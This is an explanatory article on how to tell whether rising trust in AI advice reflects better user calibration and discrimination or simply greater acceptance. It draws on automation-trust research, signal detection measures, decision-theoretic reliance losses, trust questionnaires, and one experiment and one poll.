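# Whether rising trust in AI reflects better calibration or greater acceptance

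## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's attitude that an AI system will help them when the outcome is uncertain. Trust can rise because the systems have improved, because people have learned which answers to believe, or because people have become more willing to accept whatever the system produces, right or wrong. A survey percentage alone can't show which of these happened. Telling them apart requires several distinctions, most of which are older than chatbots.

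The terms trust, reliance and calibration come from research on automation. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in Automation*, beginning with cases where people trusted automation too much or too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to step in while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Engineers call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse.

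### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves trust, which depends above all on how often it is right on the task at hand. The entry *Trust* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction for people, between trust as an attitude of the person who trusts and trustworthiness as a property of the person they trust.

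Trust depends on the task. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of trusting your neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. Someone can likewise trust a chatbot to tidy a paragraph but not to work out a drug dose. If asked how much they trust "AI", they have to average the two somehow.

Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice. Lee and See put trust and reliance at different points on a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Each step doesn't always lead to the next. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, for example, but have no time to switch it on.

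Students can trust a source of help without relying on it, or rely on one they don't trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students about the help they get from teaching assistants and from AI. One student trusted the teaching assistants' expertise but avoided asking them questions, so as not to bother them. Another thought AI was terrible at maths but used it when stuck at 2 AM, because nobody else was available. Eight interviews cannot show how common either pattern is, but they show that both happen.

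A larger experiment, reported by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) in *Not All Trust is the Same*, had a similar result. They asked 300 people to predict, with AI advice, whether particular university students would graduate or drop out. The trust participants reported afterwards correlated only weakly with how often they had agreed with the AI. Growing use of a system is therefore poor evidence that people trust it more, and growing trust is no better evidence that they use it more.

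Philosophers usually mean something more by trust. On the standard view, as Thompson (2017) describes it in *Trust without Reliance*, trust is reliance plus some further factor, and much of the debate is about what that factor is. In an often-quoted example, which *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) takes from the philosopher Annette Baier, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. On this view, a person can rely on an alarm clock but cannot, strictly speaking, trust it. Researchers who study AI users still work from Lee and See's definition, which requires only an expectation under risk, not the possibility of betrayal.

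### Calibration, and why luck does not count

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal on a chart of trust against the system's capability. Trust above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which leads to disuse.

Besides calibration, trust can be described by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose someone trusts two translation tools about equally, though one gets nearly every sentence right and the other botches a third of them. Their average level of trust may be sensible, but its resolution is poor because it barely reflects the difference between the tools. Specificity is whether someone trusts the right part of a system at the right time. A driver who trusts a car's lane-keeping but not its self-parking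 shows functional specificity, and one who takes back the wheel when snow starts to fall shows temporal specificity. Questionnaires capture little of this when they record trust as a single global self-report, which *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes is common in empirical work.

A user's trust can match a system's trustworthiness by accident. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the system's real capability would change the trust. The paper gives the example of a polished interface. Well-funded developers tend to build both better models and better interfaces, so a user who trusts a model because of its interface will often be trusting a good model. But the user would trust a worse model just as much if it had the same interface, so the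 trust is unwarranted even when the system deserves it.

The definition provides a way to test how much trust is warranted. Researchers can measure people's trust, then handicap the model, improve it, or replace it with an oracle that is always right, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the original trust was warranted, which researchers cannot learn merely by asking people whether they trust the model.

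Trust that responds to changes in a system's reliability can still be badly calibrated. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 studies, relays a warning from one of them that people whose trust changes a great deal when reliability changes may be overreacting.

### Calibration across systems and across cases

In most of the studies in that survey, researchers counted trust as calibrated if people trusted a highly reliable system more than an unreliable one. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that this is only a relative measure. People might rank two systems correctly and still overestimate both.

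A second gap separates judging a system from judging its answers. Suppose one AI system is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and a user knows this. The user follows the first system's advice in 90 cases out of 100 and the second's in 60, picking the cases at random. This user looks perfectly calibrated across systems but is not calibrated at all across individual answers. On average, the user follows 81 of the better system's 90 right answers and 9 of its 10 wrong ones, and so is as likely to follow a wrong answer as a right one.

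This user lacks discrimination, the ability to tell a system's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. Someone who has it and acts on it shows appropriate reliance, following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is usually called overreliance, and rejecting right advice underreliance. Acceptance means taking an output without regard to whether it is right. It can be hard to spot when a system is good. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people who follow everything a highly accurate system recommends will perform well, but they are merely complying with it.

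People can also gain good reason to trust a model in particular cases without its overall accuracy improving. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that does no better than a coin toss on a two-way choice, but whose errors follow a pattern. A credit-scoring model, for example, might do well on some groups of applicants and badly on others. Once an explanation reveals the pattern, a loan officer knows when to believe the model and when to ignore it.

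Judging whether trust is calibrated requires knowing which answers were right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have extended the idea of calibration to decisions where nobody can know this. In their example, a hiker in fog asks an AI tool for a route. The tool correctly picks the shorter path, but the hiker slips on it in a storm and injures their head. The path's length can be checked, but whether taking it was the right decision depends on goals and risks that nobody had specified. An AI system may also change what its user wants, which changes the standard for judging the system. These problems seriously limit the use of calibration for advice about careers or relationships, but they matter less where answers can be checked, as with sums or diagnoses that a later test confirms.

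### Three explanations of a rise in trust

In an invented example, a person disagrees with an AI system on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 80 of them. The person adopts the AI's answer 60 times, without being able to tell when it is right. A year later, on 100 similar disagreements, they report more trust and adopt the AI's answer 80 times. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, call the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's answer the reliance level. It rises from 60% to 80% in this example, and each of the last three rows of the table shows a different way this could happen.

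| | AI is right | Right answers adopted | Wrong answers adopted | Person ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 48 | 12 | 56 |
| The system improved and trust followed | 90 | 72 | 8 | 74 |
| The user discriminates better | 80 | 76 | 4 | 92 |
| The user accepts more | 80 | 64 | 16 | 68 |

If the system improved, it makes fewer mistakes, but the person may be no better than before at spotting them. The phrase "and trust followed" means that the improvement caused the rise in trust, as Jacovi and colleagues require. If a friendlier interface had caused it instead in the same year, the numbers in the row would be the same, but the requirement would not be met.

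Better discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, raises trust when a person used to hold back because they couldn't check the answers. When they have sources they can look up, they adopt nearly all the right answers and few of the wrong ones. The same skill would lower reliance on a system that is usually wrong.

Greater acceptance is the least flattering explanation, but the person in the last row still does better than at the start. They are no better at telling which answers are good and adopt four more wrong ones than before, yet they are right 68 times instead of 56 because they had been rejecting the AI's answers too often. The AI is right in 80 of these 100 disagreements, so someone who can't tell the cases apart would do best to accept its answer every time.

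Guo and colleagues define overreliance as following the AI more often than an ideal reasoner with the same information would, and underreliance as following it less often. By that standard, the person in the last row has corrected some earlier underreliance, although by the ordinary definition their overreliance has increased. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats discrimination and general readiness to take advice separately and reaches a similar result. Taking more advice helps when the AI is much better than the person and hurts when it is worse.

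A rise in trust can involve several changes at once. A new version of a chatbot may make fewer errors, cite sources that help users catch the remaining ones, and write so fluently that users check less often. One change can also lead to another, because people who rarely see mistakes have less reason to look for them and get less practice at finding them.

Better calibration and greater acceptance can both raise the share of right advice that people follow, so that figure alone cannot distinguish them. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised this share from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%), and the researchers warn against reading the result as better discrimination between right and wrong advice. The results do not prove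 that people became more accepting across the board either, since the change on wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance.

Whether a rise in trust is good therefore depends on how much people trusted the system beforehand and what it could do. Wischnewski and colleagues' survey excluded studies that compared trust with and without an explanation but ignored the system's ability, because there was no way to tell whether the extra trust was appropriate. Many of the medical papers they reviewed aimed to raise trust regardless of what the system could do. The reviewers suspected that people in health care generally trust automated systems too little, in which case some of those increases may have been warranted. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cautions that lowering trust can lead people to avoid a system altogether, without making them better at deciding when to use it.

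## How to separate better discrimination from greater acceptance

Better discrimination and greater acceptance both lead people to follow more of an AI system's correct advice, but greater acceptance also leads them to follow more of its wrong advice. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know what each person thought before seeing the AI's answer, what they decided afterwards, and which answer was correct.

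### The four outcomes of a disagreement

Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that when a person and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or just kept to their own view. When they disagree, the person has to either adopt the AI's answer or keep their own. If there are only two options, either the person or the AI must be right, so there are four possible outcomes.

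| | Person adopts the AI's answer | Person keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

The names in the table come from a scheme that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, with one measure for each row. Relative AI reliance is the share of the AI's right answers that the person adopts, and relative self-reliance is the share of its wrong answers that the person rejects. Someone who always chose correctly would score 1 on both.

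Many studies report a simpler measure, the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. It can stay the same while reliance disappears. Suppose a person and an AI agree from the start on 60 of 100 questions, and the person adopts the AI's answer on half of the other 40. The agreement rate is 80%. If they instead agree from the start on 80 questions and the person never adopts the AI's answer on the other 20, the rate is still 80%.

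The reliance level avoids this problem by counting only disagreements, but it still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) shows that if an AI is right in seven of ten recommendations and a person follows seven, the person may get between four and ten decisions right, depending on which seven they follow.

### One rise in reliance, two explanations

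In another invented example, a person disagrees with an AI on 100 two-option questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. At first the person adopts 60 of the AI's answers. Later, on 100 similar disagreements, they adopt 80. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Right answers adopted (of 70) | Wrong answers adopted (of 30) | Person ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42 | 18 | 54 |
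| A: the person accepts more | 56 | 24 | 62 |
| B: the person also discriminates better | 66 | 14 | 82 |

The person adopts right and wrong answers at the same rate, 60% at the start and 80% in A. They cannot tell good advice from bad at either time, yet they get eight more questions right in A.

Schoeffer and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If someone follows a share *a* of the AI's advice without being able to tell right advice from wrong, and the AI is right with probability *p*, their expected accuracy is *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*). Whenever *p* is above one half, accuracy rises linearly with the share of advice followed. In the example, following ten more answers means adopting seven right ones and three wrong ones on average, a net gain of four correct decisions. So a company that reports higher trust, higher reliance and better decisions among its users has not shown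 that they have become better at telling when its product is right.

People who cannot discriminate between the AI's right and wrong answers can expect at best to match its accuracy, however much of its advice they accept. The person in B ends up right on 82 questions when the AI is right on only 70, so, luck aside, they must be discriminating. A score below the AI's doesn't rule out discrimination, because people who discriminate quite well may still refuse too much of its advice.

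Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance also separate the two cases. In A, the first rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while the second falls from 0.40 to 0.20, so the person accepts more correct advice but also more wrong advice. In B, both rise, to 0.94 and 0.53. Reporting either measure alone would hide the difference.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory expresses this comparison as two numbers. Psychologists use it to describe how people distinguish a signal from noise. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people who have to spot an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Beyond AI advice* builds on their approach to model how people take advice.

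On this model, each piece of advice seems more or less plausible to the person. Right advice tends to seem more plausible than wrong advice, but some wrong advice seems more plausible than some right advice. The person adopts any advice whose plausibility passes a threshold. Sensitivity (*d′*) measures how far apart right and wrong advice lie on the person's scale of plausibility. The criterion (*c*) measures where the person sets the threshold.

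Both can be worked out from the hit rate *H*, the share of right answers adopted, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of wrong answers adopted:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means the person cannot tell right advice from wrong advice. A negative criterion means they lean towards adopting advice, and a positive one means they lean towards refusing it. The formulas assume that plausibility varies as much among pieces of right advice as among pieces of wrong advice.

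At the start of the example, the hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 0.60, so sensitivity is 0 and the criterion is −0.25. In A, both rates are 0.80, so sensitivity is still 0, but the criterion has moved to −0.84. In B, the hit rate is 66/70 and the false-alarm rate is 14/30, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.66 and a criterion of −0.75.

The criterion has moved in B too, so better discrimination accounts for only part of the rise in reliance. If the person had gained the same sensitivity but kept their old criterion of −0.25, they would have adopted about 69 answers instead of 80 and still ended up right about 82 times, as in B. Better discrimination thus explains roughly nine of the 20 extra answers they adopt and all of the improvement in their decisions. The other 11 come from a greater readiness to accept answers.

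The right threshold depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which sets out how to test people's skill at working with AI, defines overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. In A, the person refuses 14 fewer right answers but follows six more wrong ones. This is an improvement if both mistakes are equally harmful, but not if following a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as refusing a right one, as it easily could with a drug dose.

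The paper counts correcting an error as a hit, rather than adopting a right answer. This makes a trusting person's criterion positive instead of negative, so readers can compare figures from different studies only after checking what each study counts as a hit.

Small samples are also a problem because a person may adopt none of the wrong answers or all of the right ones, which makes *z* infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a standard correction that adds one half to each count and one to each total. With this correction, someone who sorted all 100 disagreements perfectly would get a sensitivity of about 4.6.

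Real data can look much like case A. *Beyond AI advice* pools ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions about subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. People's own judgement differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. These pooled rates give a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a criterion of about 0.63, which means that people were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad and tended to reject both.

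The paper compares this with a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong. Sensitivity was therefore about 0.48, hardly better than before, but the criterion was about −0.31. About 62% of disagreements ended in a correct decision, compared with 52% when people received the advice directly. Always siding with the AI would also have given about 62%, but a reader who saw only the ten-point improvement might well attribute it to better discrimination. The comparison is loose because the tie-breakers were answering the question themselves, not judging advice, and pooled rates hide differences between datasets.

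In some tasks, people could become more accurate by changing only their criterion for accepting advice. When people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, they were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they would have gained a lot by taking more advice. When they judged whether book reviews were positive or negative, they were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their criterion in that task was already close to neutral, and only much better discrimination could have helped them.

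### What the mistakes cost

Sensitivity and criterion describe the person, while Guo and colleagues measure how much performance the person loses by relying on the AI too much or too little, and how much by relying on it in the wrong cases. They were responding to a contradiction in the usual definitions of overreliance and underreliance, which case A illustrates. The person in case A is right on 62 questions and would have been right on 70 by always following the AI, which suggests that they rely on it too little. But 24 of their 38 mistakes come from following wrong advice, which suggests that they rely on it too much.

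One framework treats each disagreement as a choice between two recommendations, the person's own and the AI's, and compares the person's score with several reference points.

- The rational baseline is the best score available without looking at the individual case, by always choosing the same side. In the example it is 70, from always choosing the AI.
- The rational benchmark is the score of an ideal reasoner who looks at each case and both recommendations, and picks whichever is more likely to be right. Suppose that the evidence always settles the matter. The benchmark is then 100.
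- The difference between these two, here 30, is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources of advice. Guo and colleagues use it as their unit.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best score that the ideal reasoner could reach while adopting exactly as many of the AI's answers as the person did.

Someone who may adopt only 60 answers would score 90 by choosing 60 of the 70 right ones and refusing everything else. Someone who has to adopt 80 would also score 90, by taking all 70 right ones and ten wrong ones. The mis-reliant benchmark is therefore 90 at the start, in A and in B.

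Reliance loss is the gap between the rational benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark, divided by the unit. It is (100 − 90)/30, or 0.33, in all three cases. Discrimination loss is the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the person's actual score, divided by the same unit. It is 36/30 (1.20) at the start, 28/30 (0.93) in A, and 8/30 (0.27) in B.

By this measure, the person in A loses far more by relying on the AI in the wrong cases than by relying on it too often. But their discrimination loss has fallen from 1.20 to 0.93, although they are no better at discriminating, because there are fewer mistakes they could correct without changing the number of answers they adopt. At the start they refuse 28 right answers and adopt 18 wrong ones, so they could swap 18 wrong answers for right ones. Each swap would correct two decisions, for a gain of 36. In A they refuse only 14 right answers,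 so only 14 swaps are possible, for a gain of 28. Someone who adopts nearly every answer can wrongly refuse only a few, so poor discrimination adds less to their loss.

Schoeffer and colleagues propose another measure of how well people choose which advice to follow, and it moves in the opposite direction in A. They place a person's accuracy on a scale from 0, the worst possible for the amount of advice followed, to 1, the best possible. If the person adopts 60 answers, accuracy can range from 30 to 90. If they adopt 80, it can range from 50 to 90. The person's position on the scale falls from 0.40 at the start to 0.30 in A, but rises to 0.80 in B.

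| | Start | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0 | 0 | 1.66 |
| Criterion | −0.25 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| Reliance loss | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.20 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Quality of reliance, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

All three measures of sorting improve greatly in B. In A, the ability to sort stays at zero, but sensitivity is the only one of the three measures that doesn't change.

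The losses also depend on what an ideal reasoner could have known. Suppose that the evidence is an imperfect guide to who is right in each disagreement. In 80 disagreements it favours the AI, which is right in 66 of them. In the other 20 it favours the person, though the AI is right in four. An ideal reasoner would side with the AI in the 80 and against it in the 20, and would score 82. The person in B does the same. They follow 14 wrong answers, which counts as overreliance by the ordinary definition, but nobody could have done better on this evidence, so both of their losses are zero. For the person in A, reliance loss falls from 1.08 at the start to zero, but discrimination loss rises from 1.25 to 1.67, whereas with perfect evidence the same behaviour made discrimination loss fall.

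Discrimination loss is therefore useful for deciding what to fix, because it shows how much a person would gain from better sorting at their present level of reliance. It is a poor guide to whether people have become better judges over time, and sensitivity is a safer measure of that.

Estimating the benchmark from real data is difficult because nearly every case is different and has only one recorded outcome. Guo and colleagues calculated an upper bound by treating the recorded outcomes as if an ideal reasoner could have predicted them, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases together. They used the upper bound to reanalyse three published experiments and confirmed the conclusions with the lower bound.

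In one of these, run by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the US law school admission test with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team suspected overreliance, and people did follow the AI more often than an ideal reasoner would have. But following it too often explained very little of the gap between their performance and the ideal reasoner's. Almost all of the gap came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a warning that only lowered their general trust would have closed hardly any of it.

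### When the AI is nearly always right

If the AI were right in 95 of the 100 disagreements, a person who accepted everything would be right 95 times without any discrimination. Someone who, like the person in B, adopts 94% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones would be right only about 92 times, because they would reject two or three of the AI's five wrong answers but also five or six of its right ones.

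Schoeffer and colleagues show that the more accurate an AI is, the less of its advice people can reject without doing worse than the AI alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time, anyone who follows less than 90% of its advice is certain to do worse, however well they choose what to reject. If it is right 70% of the time, the threshold is 40%.

This has already affected research. In their experiment with hotel reviews, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's predictions. They ranked ways of presenting those predictions by trust and by performance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that an ideal reasoner who saw both the person's and the AI's recommendations would have done only slightly better than one who always followed the AI. They concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together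 than either can alone.

Discrimination is also harder to measure when the AI is good, because there are few mistakes to test it on. With only five wrong answers, each one changes the false-alarm rate by 20 percentage points. If the AI is wrong in 5% of disagreements, a researcher would need about 600 disagreements to observe 30 wrong answers. Researchers can avoid collecting that many by using test items with a known number of false statements, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes. But people who meet many errors in a test may become more suspicious than they are in ordinary use, so the test may not show the criterion they normally apply.

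### What studies measure in practice

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and narrowed 729 results to 22 studies. They left out studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switches of opinion. Even among these 22, they found no consensus on what to measure.

The reviewed studies used three competing schemes to classify reliance on AI. Ten used the "traditional view", which is based only on whether the advice and the final decision were correct. Ten used Schemmer's scheme, which also includes the person's first answer. Two used a "dominance" view, based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. If a person starts out wrong, takes the AI's correct advice and ends up right, this counts as appropriate reliance under the traditional view, correct AI reliance under Schemmer's scheme and beneficial over-reliance under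 the dominance view. If the person and the AI are both wrong and the person stays wrong, the traditional view counts this as overreliance, even though the AI may have had no influence, while Schemmer's scheme excludes such cases. Two studies could therefore report different rates of overreliance for identical behaviour.

Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of the final decision, the most common measure. Thirteen reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. A fall in overreliance is an improvement only if people still accept correct advice, since people who had become more suspicious of all advice would also accept less wrong advice. Eight studies reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right.

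In 20 of the 22 studies, people had to give their own answer at least once before they saw the AI's. This lets researchers see where a person and an AI disagree, but it may change what they are trying to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions involve no separate first answer, and that people who have given one may stick to it. Guo and colleagues found signs of such an effect when they reanalysed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it straight away, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

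Most of the studies also measured reliance one interaction at a time, and Raees and Papangelis say that researchers have neglected how reliance develops over time. This is a serious gap because explaining a rise in trust requires comparing the same measures at two dates.

### Decisions without a known right answer

Benk and Sokol object that all these measures need known right answers, which restricts them to what decision theorists call small worlds, where the possible outcomes are known and their probabilities are known or knowable. Many of the decisions for which people now consult AI belong to large worlds, where people cannot list everything that might happen and may not be sure what they want. Leonard Savage, a founder of the expected utility theory on which these measures are based, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large worlds.

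They also object that the measures cannot show whether handing the decision to an adviser was the right way to deal with the uncertainty. In their example of a hiker in fog, an experimenter would record only whether the hiker took the path that the AI recommended, but the hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced.

Decision theory addresses part of this problem. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers should judge a decision against the best use of the information the person had, not by how things turned out. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has decided well even if the day stays dry. By the same standard, the hiker's injury does not prove that following the AI was a mistake.

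The reply is hard to put into practice, however. Participants must know what their options are and how the researcher will score them, and they must have enough information to work out the best choice in principle. The researcher still has to know the true answers to measure how often each kind of evidence points the right way. Hullman and colleagues found that 39 of the 46 studies they examined drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten of those 39 gave participants enough information in even one version of the experiment.

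Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights, using an AI that predicts delays. Participants learn that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late. They also see a confidence figure for each flight, which is how often the AI is right about flights of that kind, but they don't learn how often it is right when it predicts a delay. Participants who see explanations follow more of the wrong predictions, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. Hullman and colleagues argue that even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out when to follow the AI, so the study has no standard for calling anyone's reliance excessive.

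Benk and Sokol anticipated this defence. They write that the framework of Guo and colleagues works "because, and only when, the decision problem is already settled", and that the conditions set by Hullman and colleagues exclude the decisions that matter most. They are right about this, because decision theory can separate a good decision from a lucky one but cannot supply a goal that the person has not settled on. They still accept that trust calibration is useful for well-defined problems.

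Even an open-ended decision can include questions to which the measures can be applied. For example, when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, its answers about their notice period or pension are either right or wrong.

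## What questionnaires and opinion polls record

Most claims that trust in AI is rising or falling come from asking people how much they trust it. Experimenters usually give participants a scale, which is a set of statements to rate, while pollsters tend to ask a single question. Both methods record self-reported trust, but not which of a system's answers someone accepted or whether those answers were right.

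### The main trust scales

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, published by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury in 2000, introduced the best-known scale. People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five express distrust, for instance that the system is deceptive or that the person is wary of it. Most of the other seven express trust, such as that the system is dependable. But one is only about whether the person is familiar with the system, so a score can rise just because people have used the system for longer.

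The order of the statements may also affect scores. In *Positive Bias in the "Trust in Automated Systems Survey"?*, Robert Gutzwiller and colleagues (2019) found signs that putting the distrust statements first raises scores. This could create a difference between a survey that kept that order and one that shuffled it, but it wouldn't create a rise between two surveys that used the same order.

The Human-Computer Trust scale, which Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor also published in 2000, has five parts: perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. The statements about faith come close to describing acceptance. In one, people say whether they believe the system's advice even when they aren't certain it is correct. Someone who has learned to check the system's answers might well give this statement a lower rating, and so appear to trust the system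 less.

Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2019) adds questions about the developers' intentions and about how readily a person trusts machines in general. The questions about general trust help researchers distinguish a person's tendency to trust from trust that a system has earned. In the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, by Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle, people rate how well words such as "capable" and "sincere" describe a robot or other machine, or answer that a word does not apply. The measure separates trust in the machine's abilities from moral trust.

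Researchers validate such scales by checking, among other things, that statements meant to measure the same attitude get similar answers and that better systems get higher scores. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues, 2024) tested two scales this way with 1,485 people, who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy chatbots and self-driving cars. A newer scale for AI, by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, performed well. Jian's needed changes, partly because trust and distrust turned out to be separate attitudes that the same person can hold at once, which a single total score can hide.

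Even a well-validated trust scale can't be compared directly with a system's accuracy. Suppose average trust in a system is 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is 55% of the way from the lowest score to the highest, but it doesn't mean that people expect the system to be right 55% of the time. If the system is right 73% of the time, the score alone doesn't show whether people trust it too much or too little. Researchers could instead ask people how many of the system's next 100 answers they expect to be right, and then count how many are. That would show whether people judge the system's overall accuracy correctly, but not whether they can pick out its mistakes.

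### Stated trust and behaviour in one experiment

The figures of 3.2 and 73% come from the experiment in which Spillner and colleagues had people predict whether students would graduate or drop out. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and saw data such as grades, exams passed, family background and tuition debts for 15 second-year students.

The researchers simulated the AI because a real model would have been too accurate for the purpose. Even simple models predicted these outcomes with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 70% for people in a pilot study. The researchers fixed the simulated AI's answers in advance so that it was correct for 11 of the 15 students, or 73%.

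Half the participants saw the AI's prediction straight away. The other half gave their own answer first and could then change it. Within each half, some participants also saw an explanation listing the three facts about the student that pointed most strongly to the AI's prediction. Nobody learned during the task whether a decision had been right. At the end, participants filled in a shortened version of the Human-Computer Trust scale.

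The 298 people who finished gave an average trust score of 3.22. Their final answers agreed with 73.3% of the AI's predictions, which was also the AI's accuracy. About 73% of those answers were right, no better than the AI alone. These rates imply that people agreed with about 82% of the AI's right predictions and about half of its wrong ones, so the match between agreement and accuracy doesn't show good calibration.

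People who reported more trust agreed with the AI more often, but the correlation was only 0.25. Reported trust had the same correlation with how often people switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. The two measures of behaviour correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.70. Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.25 means that differences in reported trust account for only about 6% of the differences in behaviour.

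The true link may be stronger, because 15 cases give only a rough measure of how readily someone agrees with an AI. If every participant had been equally inclined to agree, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.11 in their agreement rates. The researchers observed 0.125, so much of the variation was probably noise, which weakens a correlation. They also measured trust only once, so their result describes differences between people. Someone whose own trust rises over a year might change their behaviour more than the result suggests.

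Other results are harder to explain as noise in the correlation. People who thought they knew the subject well reported more trust than those who didn't, but the researchers found no difference in how much the two groups relied on the AI. Spillner and colleagues suggest that the more knowledgeable participants trusted the AI because its predictions confirmed their own reasoning.

Explanations raised trust in one version of the task but not in the other:

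| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI's prediction shown at once | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Own answer first | 3.20 | 3.34 |

A developer would conclude that explanations build trust after testing them only with people who answered before seeing the prediction, but might conclude the opposite after testing them only with people who saw the prediction immediately.

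Answering first also raised the odds that people would accept a wrong prediction by a little over half, whereas earlier research had suggested it would lower them. The increase appeared with and without explanations, although trust went up in one case and slightly down in the other, so a trust questionnaire could not have revealed it. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who have already thought hard about a case may be more open to a second opinion. They caution that participants had nothing real at stake, and that explanations written for a simulated AI couldn't reveal any systematic weakness in it. With only four wrong predictions, the result may also depend on which students those predictions were about.

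### A 14-point rise within one poll

*5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* (Scribner, 2026) describes a survey of 1,522 US adults that the polling company Morning Consult ran in September 2026. At first, 41% of respondents trusted AI, and 55% did after reading about 65 examples of its use, all of them positive. One example was an AI system at Johns Hopkins that cut deaths from sepsis by about 20%. Another was a tool that flagged more than 130,000 veterans at risk and helped connect them to care.

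Scribner reports a "trust bump" of 54% to 56% for each of the five most persuasive examples. These figures appear to be the shares of people who said that an example made them trust AI "somewhat" or "a lot" more. They cannot be gains in percentage points, because adding 56 points to 41% would mean that nearly everyone trusted AI. The five figures differ by less than the poll's three-point margin of error, so their order means little.

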